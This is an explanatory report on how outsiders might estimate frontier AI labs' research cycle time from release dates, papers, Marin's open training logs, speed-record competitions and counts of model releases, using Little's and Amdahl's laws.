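# Estimating how fast frontier AI labs do research from their releases, papers and other public signals

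## What is a research cycle, and what would its length tell us?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of their research is trial and error. Researchers propose a change to the way a model learns, write the code to try it, train one model with the change and one without on a cluster of computers, and compare the two to decide whether to keep the change. One pass through this loop is a research cycle. Its length matters because experiments build on each other. A lab that finds out in three days whether an idea works can start on the follow-up while a slower lab is still waiting for its first result.

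No frontier lab publishes the length of its research cycle. Outsiders see model releases, papers, test scores and whatever else the labs disclose. Whether any of these can serve as a proxy for it depends on how the cycle is defined, and people use "research speed" for several different durations.

### From an idea to a release

Cycle time is the elapsed time from a stated research idea to an experimental result that the lab accepts or rejects. Integration time is the additional time until an accepted idea becomes part of a main training run, the long and expensive run that produces a model the lab means to use. Release lag is the time between a model becoming usable inside the lab and its public release.

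At a hypothetical lab, a researcher suggests on 2 March that a model would learn mathematics better if the hardest problems came late in training instead of throughout. She spends four days writing the code, the experiment runs for five days, and the analysis takes a day. Her team accepts the idea on 12 March, so the cycle time is 10 days. The lab then repeats the test on a larger model, checks that the new ordering does not conflict with other accepted changes, and waits for the next main training run. That run starts on 1 May, so the integration time is 50 days. Training ends on 1 August. Staff then use the finished model for 45 days, while the lab tests it for safety and prepares the launch, before the public release on 15 September.

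The research cycle took up 10 of the 197 days from suggestion to release. (The 92-day training run also delays the release, but it isn't part of any of the three durations.) Suppose the lab halves its cycle time to five days. If every later step moved up by five days, the model would come out on 10 September instead of 15 September, and nobody outside the lab would notice. More likely, the release date would not change, because the main run starts on 1 May either way. The lab could try more ideas one after another before then, so any effect would show up in how good the model is.

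Rejected ideas are even harder to see from outside the lab. If the team had dropped the new ordering on 12 March, the cycle would have been just as long and the lab would have learned just as much, but there would have been no integration time, no release and quite possibly no paper.

The definition also leaves labs some choice about when a cycle starts and ends. A lab that counted from when the computers start running, rather than from when the researcher states the idea, would report 6 days for the same piece of work. If labs ever publish their cycle times, two that work at the same speed could report very different figures.

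### Six kinds of work inside the cycle

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a finer breakdown. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy task by task. O\*NET's entry for computer scientists was too vague to be useful (its first task is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software"), so Epoch AI made its own list of more than sixty tasks for frontier labs, in six categories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about how much of the company's research work AI agents have taken over, uses the six categories as phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate.

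Deciding means choosing what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. In the invented lab, a team lead agrees that the ordering of problems is worth testing. Design turns the suggestion into a specification, such as which two models to train and what to measure. Building covers code and datasets. Running covers training and evaluation runs and the hardware they use. The researcher then analyses and communicates the results, and the cycle returns to deciding, where the lead accepts the suggestion, rejects it or tries again. In this example, the researcher's four days of coding include design, and her day of analysis includes the write-up and the lead's verdict.

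Other breakdowns are similar. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses four stages, from coming up with ideas to analysing results. In earlier interviews with Epoch AI, AI researchers described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which hypotheses came quickly and implementation was the slow part.

Epoch AI's taxonomy sorts research work into categories, each with inputs and outputs, but doesn't measure how long the work takes. The "Run" category, for instance, might have a benchmark (a standard test for models) and its supporting software as inputs, and a set of final results as output. It has three subcategories: monitoring runs in progress, keeping large clusters healthy, and keeping the service to customers stable. The last of these can take many working hours without making any experiment finish sooner. Epoch AI also rates each task from 0,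 where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement. A task could rise from 2 to 5 without shortening the cycle if something else was holding up the cycle.

Epoch AI cautions that future AI systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research. This possibility also makes cycle time a weaker measure. If an AI system tries ten thousand small variations overnight, it is unclear what counts as a stated idea or when the lab accepted it.

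OpenAI's description of the research process includes work done after the cycle ends. Researchers design improvements, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test the improvements at scale, catch bugs and misbehaviour in training, and "integrate winning ideas into a core training run". OpenAI writes that a failure at any step can constrain the entire loop. A lab with a very short cycle could therefore still be slow if it has a backlog of accepted ideas to integrate into the main run.

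### Speed and volume

A lab that finishes twice as many experiments as last year has not necessarily become faster at any of them. It may just be running more side by side. The relation between speed and volume is exact, and factories, hospitals and computer designers have used it for decades under the name of Little's law. In Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, its discoverer gives the version for operations managers, which in the terms used here reads:

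work in progress = throughput × cycle time

Work in progress is the number of experiments under way at one moment, and throughput is the number finished per unit of time. All three quantities are averages over some period.

| Experiments under way | Finished per day | Mean cycle time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 days |
| 200 | 20 | 10 days |
| 100 | 20 | 5 days |

In the middle row, the lab produces twice as much as in the top row, but each idea takes just as long. In the bottom row, output has also doubled, and each answer arrives in half the time. An outsider who knew only the throughput could not tell these two labs apart. Throughput per researcher doesn't help either. When OpenAI reports that each of its active experimenters now runs more experiments, the cycle may have shortened, or the researchers may have more experiments running at once.

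The proof adds up the days spent on experiments. At the lab in the top row, each experiment under way adds one experiment-day to the total every day, so with 100 under way at a time, the total reaches 3,000 after 30 days. Dividing that total by the 30 days gives the average number under way, 100. Dividing it by the 300 experiments that passed through gives the average time each one took, 10 days. Because both averages come from the same total, either can be calculated from the other and the number of experiments per day. Little's physical explanation is that a customer standing in a queue, and so counted in it, is also accumulating waiting time.

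The law needs very few assumptions. It holds whatever order the lab takes up its experiments in, and whether they arrive evenly or in bursts. It also holds for any subset, such as one team's experiments. But as Little points out, it is a tool for measuring a period that is over, not for forecasting.

Growth is one of two traps that matter for AI labs in particular. When a lab is expanding fast, dividing the average number of experiments under way by the number finished per day only approximates the cycle time. Suppose a lab starts the month with 100 experiments under way, ends it with 200 and finishes 10 a day throughout, which means it must have started more than 13 a day. With an average of 150 under way, dividing by the finishing rate gives 15 days, while dividing by the starting rate gives about 11. Little's exact result for a period that begins and ends with work under way counts only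 the days inside the period, so it doesn't quite give the cycle time either.

The mean can also be misleading. If 90 experiments take one day each and 10 take 91 days, the mean is 10 days, though no experiment took close to that long. If the lab then runs another 90 one-day experiments, the mean drops to 5.7 days, even though nothing has got faster. A falling mean could therefore reflect faster research or a shift towards smaller experiments, and telling these apart requires comparing experiments of similar size.

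More work in progress can also lengthen the cycle. Little shows a load test in which a computer server handled more and more requests until, at about 18 a second, the queue began to slow it down and further requests were effectively lost. He also describes hospital emergency departments that are short of nurses, where bringing in more doctors leaves patients waiting for nurses and the extra doctors idle. A research lab has the same problem if its AI agents write experiments faster than its computers can run them.

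### When only one step gets faster

Amdahl's law describes how much a lab gains from speeding up a single step. Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, which considered how much a computer would gain from many processors working side by side. He observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, which seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it out. He thought engineers might halve this housekeeping but were unlikely to cut it to a third. The remaining housekeeping alone would limit the whole machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one, however many processors it had.

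In general, if a step takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the new total is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* times the old one, and the overall speed-up is 1 divided by that number.

If an AI assistant makes coding ten times faster, the researcher's 4 days of coding shrink to 0.4. Her 5 days of computing and 1 day of analysis don't change, so the cycle falls from 10 days to 6.4, an overall speed-up of 1.56. If coding took no time at all, the cycle would still take 6 days, a speed-up of 1.67. Making coding ten times faster therefore gives nearly all the possible benefit, and further improvement in the assistant's coding could save at most another 0.4 days.

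Computing's share of the cycle has grown from half of the original 10 days to 78% of the 6.4. OpenAI expects this pattern in its own work, with the least automatable tasks taking a larger share of researchers' effort. Compute (the processing capacity for training, testing and running models) may also become more important, in its view, as other bottlenecks shrink.

The speed-up depends on each step's share of the time, and the shares in this example are made up. If coding took 8 of the 10 days, making it ten times faster would give a speed-up of 3.6. Epoch AI's interviewees said implementation was the slow part, which suggests larger gains. But those interviews predate the coding agents of 2026, and a lab that has since automated much of its coding may already be close to the largest speed-up that faster coding can give.

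The ceiling can also change, because Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, and a lab can alter it. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which AI researchers said that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck even with abundant cognitive labour, because expensive experiments take time to run. But AI could also help a lab design better experiments, run them at smaller scale or favour ideas that need no large experiment. If the researcher in the example could settle her question with half the computing, the cycle would fall from 6.4 days to 3.9 and the speed-up would rise to 2.56. Forethought's range for the overall gain in pace is 2 to 20 times, which reflects how little anyone knows about the strength of the bottleneck.

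Experts disagree about whether bottlenecks will limit how much AI speeds up research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with participants from frontier labs, government and academia. One of several futures it describes is an "Amdahl's law model", in which AI automates coding and running experiments, but nobody manages to automate inventing new research programmes or operating data centres, so those set the pace. Other participants expected such bottlenecks to be overcome one by one. Amdahl himself wrote that computer engineers had kept overcoming obstacles, even though it was hard to foresee how.

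### Capability, uplift and recursive self-improvement

Cycle time measures how quickly a lab gets answers, not how good its models are. For model quality, researchers use a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The most common one is the Epoch Capabilities Index. A combined score is useful because a single benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models once they answer nearly everything correctly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) names the index as one of two common measures of capability and adds that both have flaws. In the paper's model, capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better algorithms, so a lab could raise its score by buying more chips without shortening its research cycle.

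Uplift is how many times more work a researcher does, or how many times faster, with AI than without it. The assistant in the example gives an uplift of 10 on coding but 1.56 on the whole cycle, so an uplift figure means little unless one knows which work it covers. Anecdotes tend to cover favourable cases. One successful researcher at the Georgetown workshop said that, on well-chosen tasks, AI models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Toner and colleagues also cite a study in which AI tools slowed some software developers down.

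Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. In its full form, the process needs no humans. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, described the idea in the mid-1960s, before the phrase existed. He wrote that a machine more intelligent than people could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Cunningham and colleagues find that people use the phrase inconsistently. Some mean any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include most technologies in history, and others mean only a fully automated process. A fall in cycle time could be evidence that AI is helping with the research, but it would not show that the resulting models help more than their predecessors did, which a feedback loop requires.

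### Why the number stays private

Labs have commercial reasons to keep their cycle time secret. A rival who knew it could work out how quickly they can test and copy a published idea, and perhaps whether they are short of compute. OpenAI promises to remain open about its progress towards recursive self-improvement "while balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information". Chan and colleagues accept that some figures are too sensitive to publish, and suggest that labs share those only with auditors or key government decision makers, or that governments collect them confidentially and publish industry totals.

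Concern about publicity can lead labs to disclose results or to withhold them. Chan and colleagues expect labs with strong results on tests of AI research ability to share them for marketing and recruiting, while weak results may go unreported. Labs have more reason to withhold evidence that AI systems do better without human partners, since it could make the public fear unemployment or an uncontrollable intelligence explosion. A lab's disclosures are therefore unlikely to be a representative sample of what it knows.

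The labs may also lack a good figure. OpenAI describes its measurement efforts as preliminary, and a lab would have to log when each idea was first stated and when someone reached a verdict on it to measure cycle time properly. Fortune (2026) called the picture in OpenAI's post "unusually granular", but the post does not give the time from idea to verdict.

Outsiders want to know how long a research cycle takes because AI research could accelerate without their noticing. Toner and colleagues report that participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed about how likely a runaway acceleration is but broadly agreed that it is possible. In the most worrying version, research speeds up enormously in secret inside the companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate in the world. Public evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from what Toner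 and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Policymakers also need the estimate, according to Chan and colleagues, because they have to decide what labs must report and how to match regulatory thresholds to the real pace of automation, and public institutions already take years to respond to a new technology.

People who ask labs for more data seldom ask for the time from idea to result. None of the fourteen metrics that Chan and colleagues propose measures it. The closest is a log of how researchers divide their working hours, which would miss the five days when the invented researcher's computers were running and she was doing something else. The biggest gaps Cunningham and colleagues want labs to fill are the growth of algorithmic efficiency, how research spending is divided between people, data and compute, and the share of technical advances that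 AI produces. They found no public data on how much compute labs use to run AI models for their own research.

That leaves outsiders with what they can count, such as release dates and papers, which are among the easiest things in the field to measure. Epoch AI warns against "streetlighting", or extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure.

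## How long does an idea take to test where the work is public?

A few projects train language models in public and date their records as they go. Marin is one of the best documented. It began at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models and publishes its code, data and results, including those of failed runs. An outsider can use its records to estimate cycle time and integration time, the two durations that frontier labs keep private, and to see how much of either shows up in release dates and papers.

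Marin's *Experiments* defines an experiment as a unit of inquiry with a specific hypothesis or goal, and the team opens a numbered public thread for each one. The time from when a thread opens to when it reaches a conclusion would be very close to the cycle time. But Marin's summaries mostly give the conclusion without those dates, so an outsider has to work out the intervals from report dates, run names and counts of training steps.

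### Hours for a small model, weeks for a large one

The smallest tests take hours. In a set of trials from October 2024, Marin's best fast run took about two hours to train a model with 150 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and two and a half hours for one with 330 million. Tests on larger models don't always take much longer, because researchers can stop a run as soon as it goes wrong. In August 2024 the team tried to reproduce a published model with 7 billion parameters and went through five versions, whose names appear to include the dates 20, 21 and 22 August. The first was unstable, so the team made the second, which has the same date in its name, learn in smaller steps. By the fifth, the team had concluded that one setting of the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model during training) was important and that another might not matter. If these are start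 dates, the team reached a first judgment on each idea in about a day.

*929 MoE*, a log from spring 2025, covers slower work on a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some parts of the network, called experts, handle any given piece of text. It has entries for 10, 15 and 29 April and 5 May, at intervals of five, fourteen and six days. In the first test, the new design learned more than an ordinary model from the same amount of computing, but it used the hardware about a third less efficiently, so the ordinary model was ahead after equal time. In the second test, a method for spreading work evenly across the experts looked clearly better after 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text). After 42 billion, the gain was only about 0.01 in loss, the measure of a model's prediction errors, so stopping early would have given a faster answer but overestimated the benefit.

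These gaps between entries are not cycle times. The log doesn't record when each run began, and if the runs overlapped, the gaps depend as much on how many ran at once as on how long each took.

Marin's main run of 2025, which trained a model with 32 billion parameters, gives better evidence on large experiments. The team changed the recipe repeatedly during the run, and Marin's retrospective gives the training step for most of the changes. Steps convert into days only roughly. The run was already under way when the team created its progress report, *Tootsie 32B*, on 30 April, and *Marin 32B Base*, an entry in LLM Reference's unofficial catalogue, dates the release to 25 October 2025. Counting restarts and an abandoned final phase, the run took about 226,000 steps in six months, or nearly 1,300 a day.

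| Change to the 32-billion-parameter run | Steps until a clear result or the next fix | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter limit on gradients | 15,800 | 12 days |
| Limit on unusually large updates | 7,800 | 6 days |
| QK-Norm | 200–300 | 4–6 hours |
| First cooldown | 30,000 | 23 days |
| Second cooldown | 32,000 | 25 days |

The team made the first three changes because the loss kept jumping suddenly, or spiking. It tried two ways of limiting how far a single step could change the model, one after the other, but neither stopped the spikes. It also accidentally switched off the second limit for much of the time, so the six days are not a clean measurement. The loss did not fully recover from a spike at about step 80,000. The team rebuilt the optimizer's internal state, then tried a different optimizer called Muon, and gave up on both after short runs. Finally it added QK-Norm, which keeps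 the numbers inside the model's attention mechanism from growing out of control. The spikes disappeared, and the loss caught up within 6.5 billion tokens according to Marin's report on the spikes, or about 10 billion according to the retrospective.

Adding QK-Norm, the fix that worked, showed its first results within hours, although the team needed longer to be sure that the spikes would not return. The team had already spent weeks on other fixes. Other labs had reported that QK-Norm helps against spikes, but Marin had left it out because its 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial were stable without it. Faster computers would have shortened each attempt but would not have helped the team choose which fix to try first.

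The team could not get quick answers from the cooldown, the last phase of training, when it made the learning steps smaller and switched to better data. About 30,000 steps into the first attempt, the loss on the training data shifted abruptly, and the team suspected its shuffling software, which could place similar texts close together. It also discovered that it had accidentally trained the model on questions from a mathematics test. It fixed both problems and repeated the cooldown from the beginning, which took another 32,000 steps. An AI assistant that wrote the new shuffling code instantly would have saved almost none of that time.

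Even the people who did the work can get the dates wrong. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), written by the Marin team, dates the start of the run to June, but it had begun at least a month earlier. Using 1 June as the start date would make every estimate in the table about a fifth shorter.

### Waiting for computers, people and decisions

In Owen's 2024 interviews for Epoch AI, researchers blamed implementation for slow experiments, while Forethought's interviewees expected compute to become the bottleneck. Marin's records include delays from implementation, from compute and from a third cause.

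The team was clearly short of compute. The 32-billion-parameter run started on four groups of Google chips that other users could reclaim at any time. The team dropped to three groups at step 18,500, as spare capacity ran short, and moved to a reserved cluster of older chips at step 21,010. It was also short of people. By June it had one full-time research engineer and a few PhD students advising. According to the Google Open Source Blog, one researcher kept the run going all summer while working mostly on other Marin projects. Chan and colleagues cite Marin as an example of how hard it is to monitor a large training run, and they found little data on how well AI systems can help with that.

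An experiment can also wait for someone to start it. On 23 March 2026, Anthropic's Claude, working as a coding agent, submitted Marin's *Add gated norm support and ablation launch script* (2026), which contained the code to compare a model with and without an extra component. On 16 April an automatic notice marked the submission as stale after 23 days without activity, and the experiment's thread contains no result. The comparison needed about 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations, one ten-thousandth of what Marin used for a large run that spring, so a lack of compute probably wasn't the reason. The team may have had other priorities. The agent had finished the coding, but the idea still had no reported result. This fits Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one step shortens the whole process only as far as the remaining steps allow.

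Marin's *run-research* instructions for its agents would make such delays measurable. For each experiment, agents must write a timestamped log entry with the hypothesis, the result and the next action. They must also post a public update at every milestone and at least every six hours, and keep a dated list of decisions and an index of negative results.

### From an accepted idea to a large model

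Marin's work on mixtures of experts gives both durations for one idea. The log begins on 10 April 2025. On 19 May the team reported in *MoE vs Dense 1b* that a mixture-of-experts model significantly outperformed an ordinary one after training on the same amount of text, so the whole series of tests took 39 days. On 24 May 2026, Liang (2026) announced in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the project had finished training a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, launched about a month earlier. If the team accepted the idea on 19 May 2025, the integration time, measured to the launch, was about eleven months.

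For roughly the first half of that period, the small team was still busy with the 32-billion-parameter run, so reaching a conclusion about mixtures of experts sooner would probably not have let the large run start earlier. Marin's release dates are equally poor evidence of how long it takes to test an idea. It released its 8-billion-parameter model in May 2025 and its 32-billion-parameter model in October, and in the five months between, individual tests took from a few hours to nearly four weeks.

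Labs also differ in how long they take to adopt the same idea. Muon, the optimizer that failed in Marin's run, was already popular when the team tried it. According to *‘MoE NN’ directory*, an online bibliography, the Chinese lab Moonshot AI published two relevant papers in 2025, and therefore less than twelve months apart. One was on training with Muon, and the other was on Kimi K2, a large model that uses a variant called MuonClip. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model that the company Arcee also trained with Muon.

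Marin, by contrast, had switched to Muon mid-run without retuning the schedule, and concluded that it needed to spend more time with the optimizer at small scale. On 12 September, Xu's *Qwen 3 speedruns (QK Norm, Muon)* presented Muon runs on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. From Marin's work alone, Muon would look like an idea that failed in 2025, but according to Moonshot's papers it went into a large model within months.

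The time between a paper on a method and a paper on a large model that uses it depends partly on how long integration takes and partly on when the lab chooses to publish. A lab can publish a method while still testing it, after deciding to use it, or only when the finished model comes out. In the last case, the measured lag is zero, however long integration took. The lag also excludes the time the original experiment took, because that experiment ended before the first paper. If a second lab picks up the idea, the lag includes the time before anyone there tried it.

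Recent lags also look shorter than they are. Suppose someone lists, in October 2026, all the ideas that labs first published in October 2025 and have since used in a large model. Every lag on that list is at most a year, because ideas that take longer are not on it yet. A similar list for October 2022 can include lags of up to four years. Comparing the two lists would make labs appear to be adopting ideas faster even if nothing had changed.

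These histories are also biased because they contain only successes. Marin is unusual in publishing its failures. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* gives sixteen conclusions, and in five of them the change made no major difference or was not worth the trouble. Three of the five were attempts to improve the last phase of training with reformatted text from Wikipedia, arXiv and StackExchange.

Marin's own record has gaps too. The list covers only experiments with at least one run or report, so it omits ideas the team dropped before running anything. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, which released the logs of about 2,000 runs on Marin, notes that many smaller runs took place elsewhere beforehand.

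Leaving out the failures could make research look either slower or faster than it is. Bad ideas can fail within a day, as in the attempt to reproduce the 7-billion-parameter model. But in the effort to fix the spikes, the failed fixes took one or two weeks each, while the successful one showed its effect in hours.

### Have public speed records accelerated?

Public competitions to make software faster avoid some of these problems, because each accepted improvement has a date and a measured size. If AI were speeding up the search for better algorithms, the records should start to fall faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested for this in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (14 August 2026). It collected seven series of improvements to algorithms, took January 2026 as the point when an effect of AI might become visible, and found no clear change in the rate of improvement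 in any of them.

Two of the seven concern the training of AI models. In the nanoGPT speedrun, participants train a language model to a fixed loss on fixed hardware in as little time as possible. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training has become about 700 times faster since GPT-2 in 2019, which is a doubling in speed roughly every nine months. Five of the contributions are attributed to AI, and together account for a fairly small share of the progress. There was little progress from January to August 2025 and regular progress from September on, and METR thinks it conceivable that participants used AI without saying so.

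The other competition is to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, as quickly as possible. The company Hiverge used an AI system to cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is not outstanding by the standards of earlier records.

The remaining series cover the compression of Wikipedia, the chess program Stockfish, two measures of progress in mixed-integer programming (a type of optimization problem common in industry) and the theory of matrix multiplication. Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of acceleration. Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed-integer problems, got 8% to 14% faster with each of three annual releases, then only 0.6% faster in 2025. Some of these series have too few data points or change too slowly to show much about 2026. Nobody has improved the compression record since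 October 2023, and Gurobi publishes only one figure a year.

METR did find a sharp acceleration elsewhere, in the disclosure of security flaws. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. So the method can detect a large effect of AI.

METR is somewhat puzzled to find no acceleration in optimization. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported new best results on all five optimization problems they attempted, at trivial cost. METR offers four possible explanations for the difference between fields. People may spend far more on using AI to find security flaws than to find better algorithms. AI may be worse at some kinds of discovery, labs may keep their discoveries secret, and poor data may hide an acceleration. METR's own data may have this last problem, since AI agents collected and analysed the data and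 METR expects that some mistakes remain.

AI labs seem most likely to keep secret the algorithms that matter to them, though they do announce some gains. Google DeepMind said in May 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one component of the Gemini models' training software 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored a training process whose results made the company's models generate text over 15% more efficiently. But these are isolated announcements, and without a record of earlier gains, outsiders can't tell whether the new ones came faster than usual. Anthropic also limits how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps with frontier model development, so people competing for public records may get less out of it than Anthropic's own staff could.

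Even a complete list of records would not reveal how long an idea takes to test. If the easy improvements are gone, participants may have to test twice as many ideas for each new record, so records would fall at the same rate even if testing became twice as fast. A training run in the CIFAR-10 competition takes about two seconds, so computing time can hardly be what slows participants down, even if they repeat each run hundreds of times to rule out luck.

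### How far can a small project stand in for a frontier lab?

Small models predict some properties of large ones very well. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a forecast based on small models came within 0.2% of the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model and used 300 times less compute than the large model. The team also published a forecast of this kind, an expected loss of 2.252, before it launched the 129-billion-parameter run. A frontier lab that can do the same doesn't need a run of several weeks to test most of its ideas, and its typical test cycle could be closer to the hours or days that Marin's tests take.

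The forecasts hold only if the recipe keeps working as the model grows, and small tests cannot guarantee that. Marin had no warning of the spikes at 32 billion parameters from either its 8-billion model or the 70-billion trial. Frontier labs train larger models than Marin does, so they can expect problems that no public project has met.

Team size is only a limited obstacle to the comparison. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model tied on Marin's own tests with Olmo 3 32B, another fully open model, which a much larger team released about a month later, according to the Google Open Source Blog. But Marin's figures in days are not a reliable guide to OpenAI or Anthropic, because a project with one full-time engineer and borrowed chips has different delays from a company with its own data centres and many researchers competing to use them.

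The number of training steps a test needs is more likely to carry over to other organisations, since it depends on the model and the data rather than the organisation. The shuffling problem appeared after 30,000 steps, which took Marin about 23 days. On a cluster that ran the same steps ten times as fast, it would have appeared in a little over two days.

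## How much faster are frontier labs releasing models?

People often cite public release dates as evidence that frontier labs are speeding up, but counts of releases disagree on how much. Between 2024 and 2026, the rate of model releases more than tripled in one count, rose by about 70% in another and did not change in a third count. The counts differ mainly in which models and labs they include.

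### What the popular counts include

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts releases from five labs between the start of 2023 and June 2026. It tests a remark by Wharton professor Ethan Mollick that labs whose AI helps to improve AI should release models faster, and that this speedup was visible only at Anthropic and OpenAI. The count includes new flagship models and major versions but not point releases or minor checkpoints. Over the full period, Anthropic made 13 releases, OpenAI 11, Google 8, Meta 7 and DeepSeek 5. In the latest four quarters, Anthropic made 6, OpenAI 5, Google 4, DeepSeek 2 and Meta none. SwiftAlerts concludes that Anthropic roughly tripled its yearly rate and OpenAI more than doubled its rate, while the other three labs did not accelerate.

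The counts are so small that a few judgment calls decide the result. SwiftAlerts treats Google's four releases as a late catch-up, although Google was only one release behind OpenAI. It also counts GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which look a lot like point releases. It omits Muse Spark, which Meta released on 8 April 2026 and which Epoch AI lists almost 20 points above Llama 4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. SwiftAlerts describes Meta's series as "Llama 1 through 4", so it may have missed Muse Spark because of the new name.

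In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship text and reasoning models from seven labs (the same five plus xAI and Moonshot), counting same-day launches by one lab as a single release. The average gap between releases was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026 up to mid-July. If that trend continued, there would be a new flagship every day by about 2029, though Segreto doubts it will. Labs have switched from saving their improvements for one big annual release to shipping them in smaller steps, a change they can make only once.

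The meaning of "flagship" can also change over the years. Segreto's average gap between OpenAI releases was 103 days in 2024 and 35 days in 2026, or about four releases in 2024 and about six in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's table lists OpenAI model releases on eight dates in 2024 and on six between January and mid-July 2026. Segreto therefore seems to have counted about half of OpenAI's launches in 2024 and nearly all of them in 2026, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration.

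The Top Frontier LLMs Release Tracker, which covers ten labs, shows 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report, extracted these figures and warns that its extraction may contain errors. The count includes public frontier language models of any size, but not fine-tuned versions, research checkpoints or models for images and video. By 31 July 2026, it had reached 55 for the year, a yearly rate of about 94. Growth on this list has slowed sharply, from a factor of 2.6 in 2024 to 1.5 in 2025 and, at that rate, 1.1 in 2026. Segreto's count of flagships, by contrast, doubled in 2025 and was on course to grow by about another 80% in 2026.

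Looser counting rules give much larger numbers. LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker*, which includes minor variants such as "GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal", counted 32 models released by OpenAI alone in 180 days. It also reported 37 releases across the industry in the latest 30 days, 30% fewer than in the previous 30 days.

### More labs and more tiers

The total number of releases across labs can rise without any lab getting faster. Suppose five labs each release four models a year, for a total of 20, or one every 18 days. If five more labs start releasing at the same rate, the total rises to 40 and the average gap falls to 9 days, but each lab still releases one model a quarter.

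New labs did enter in these years. In Epoch AI's table, which starts in 2023, xAI first appears in December 2024, Moonshot in July 2025 and Thinking Machines in July 2026. The top of the field has also become more crowded. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, scored six labs above 50 points on its index in July 2026, whereas one or two labs at a time had led for most of the period since late 2022.

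Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest contributors to Segreto's data, sped up about as much as the industry as a whole, at least by Segreto's definition of a flagship. From 2024 to 2026, the gap between releases shrank by a factor of 4 at Anthropic (from 116 days to 29), about 3 at OpenAI and 3.6 for all labs pooled together. The two labs made roughly half of all the releases in both years. These figures don't fully support Segreto's claim that the industry-wide acceleration is largely a composition effect, meaning that it comes from the growing number of labs. Pooling does explain why the industry's gap is 8 days when no single lab's is close to that.

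Releasing a model in several tiers inflates a release count, just as tracking more labs does. OpenAI launched GPT-4 as a single model in March 2023, but it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, which count as three models but one launch. Counting launch days doesn't fix this if a lab releases a family over several dates. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and its Mini and Nano versions on 17 March. Google's Gemini 4 had three versions, Hydrogen, Argon and Carbon, until Google added a fourth, Neon, on 23 November (Willison, 2026). One generation of models can therefore count as one release or four, depending on how the lab packages it and how the tracker counts.

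### Counting only models that set a record

A stricter rule is to count a release only if the model scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than every model before it. This excludes most extra tiers and weaker models, and avoids the need to define a flagship. Applying the rule to Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 gives 18 releases, starting with GPT-4.

| Count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, at a yearly rate |
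|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keenable: frontier language models, ten labs | 21 | 55 | 84 | 94 |
| Segreto: flagships, seven labs | 8 (from March) | 12 | 24 | 43 |
| Records on Epoch AI's index | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

The number of records per year jumped after 2023, when nothing beat GPT-4 for almost a year, and has barely changed since. The yearly rate for 2026 is based on four records in eight months, and later data may raise it. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's index, shows the record passing from one lab to another 12 times by November 2026. Epoch AI's data show nine such changes by September. If Globaia's 12 include those nine, labs set at least three more records in the autumn, for a total of at least seven in 2026, as many as in all of 2025.

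According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and a typical model keeps it for about seven weeks. That count includes cases in which OpenAI replaced its own model at the top, which Globaia's count leaves out.

Very few labs set any records. The table below also includes a looser version of the rule, which counts a model if it beats the lab's own previous best.

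| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Beat every earlier model** | | | | |
| OpenAI | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Beat the lab's own earlier models** | | | | |
| OpenAI | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
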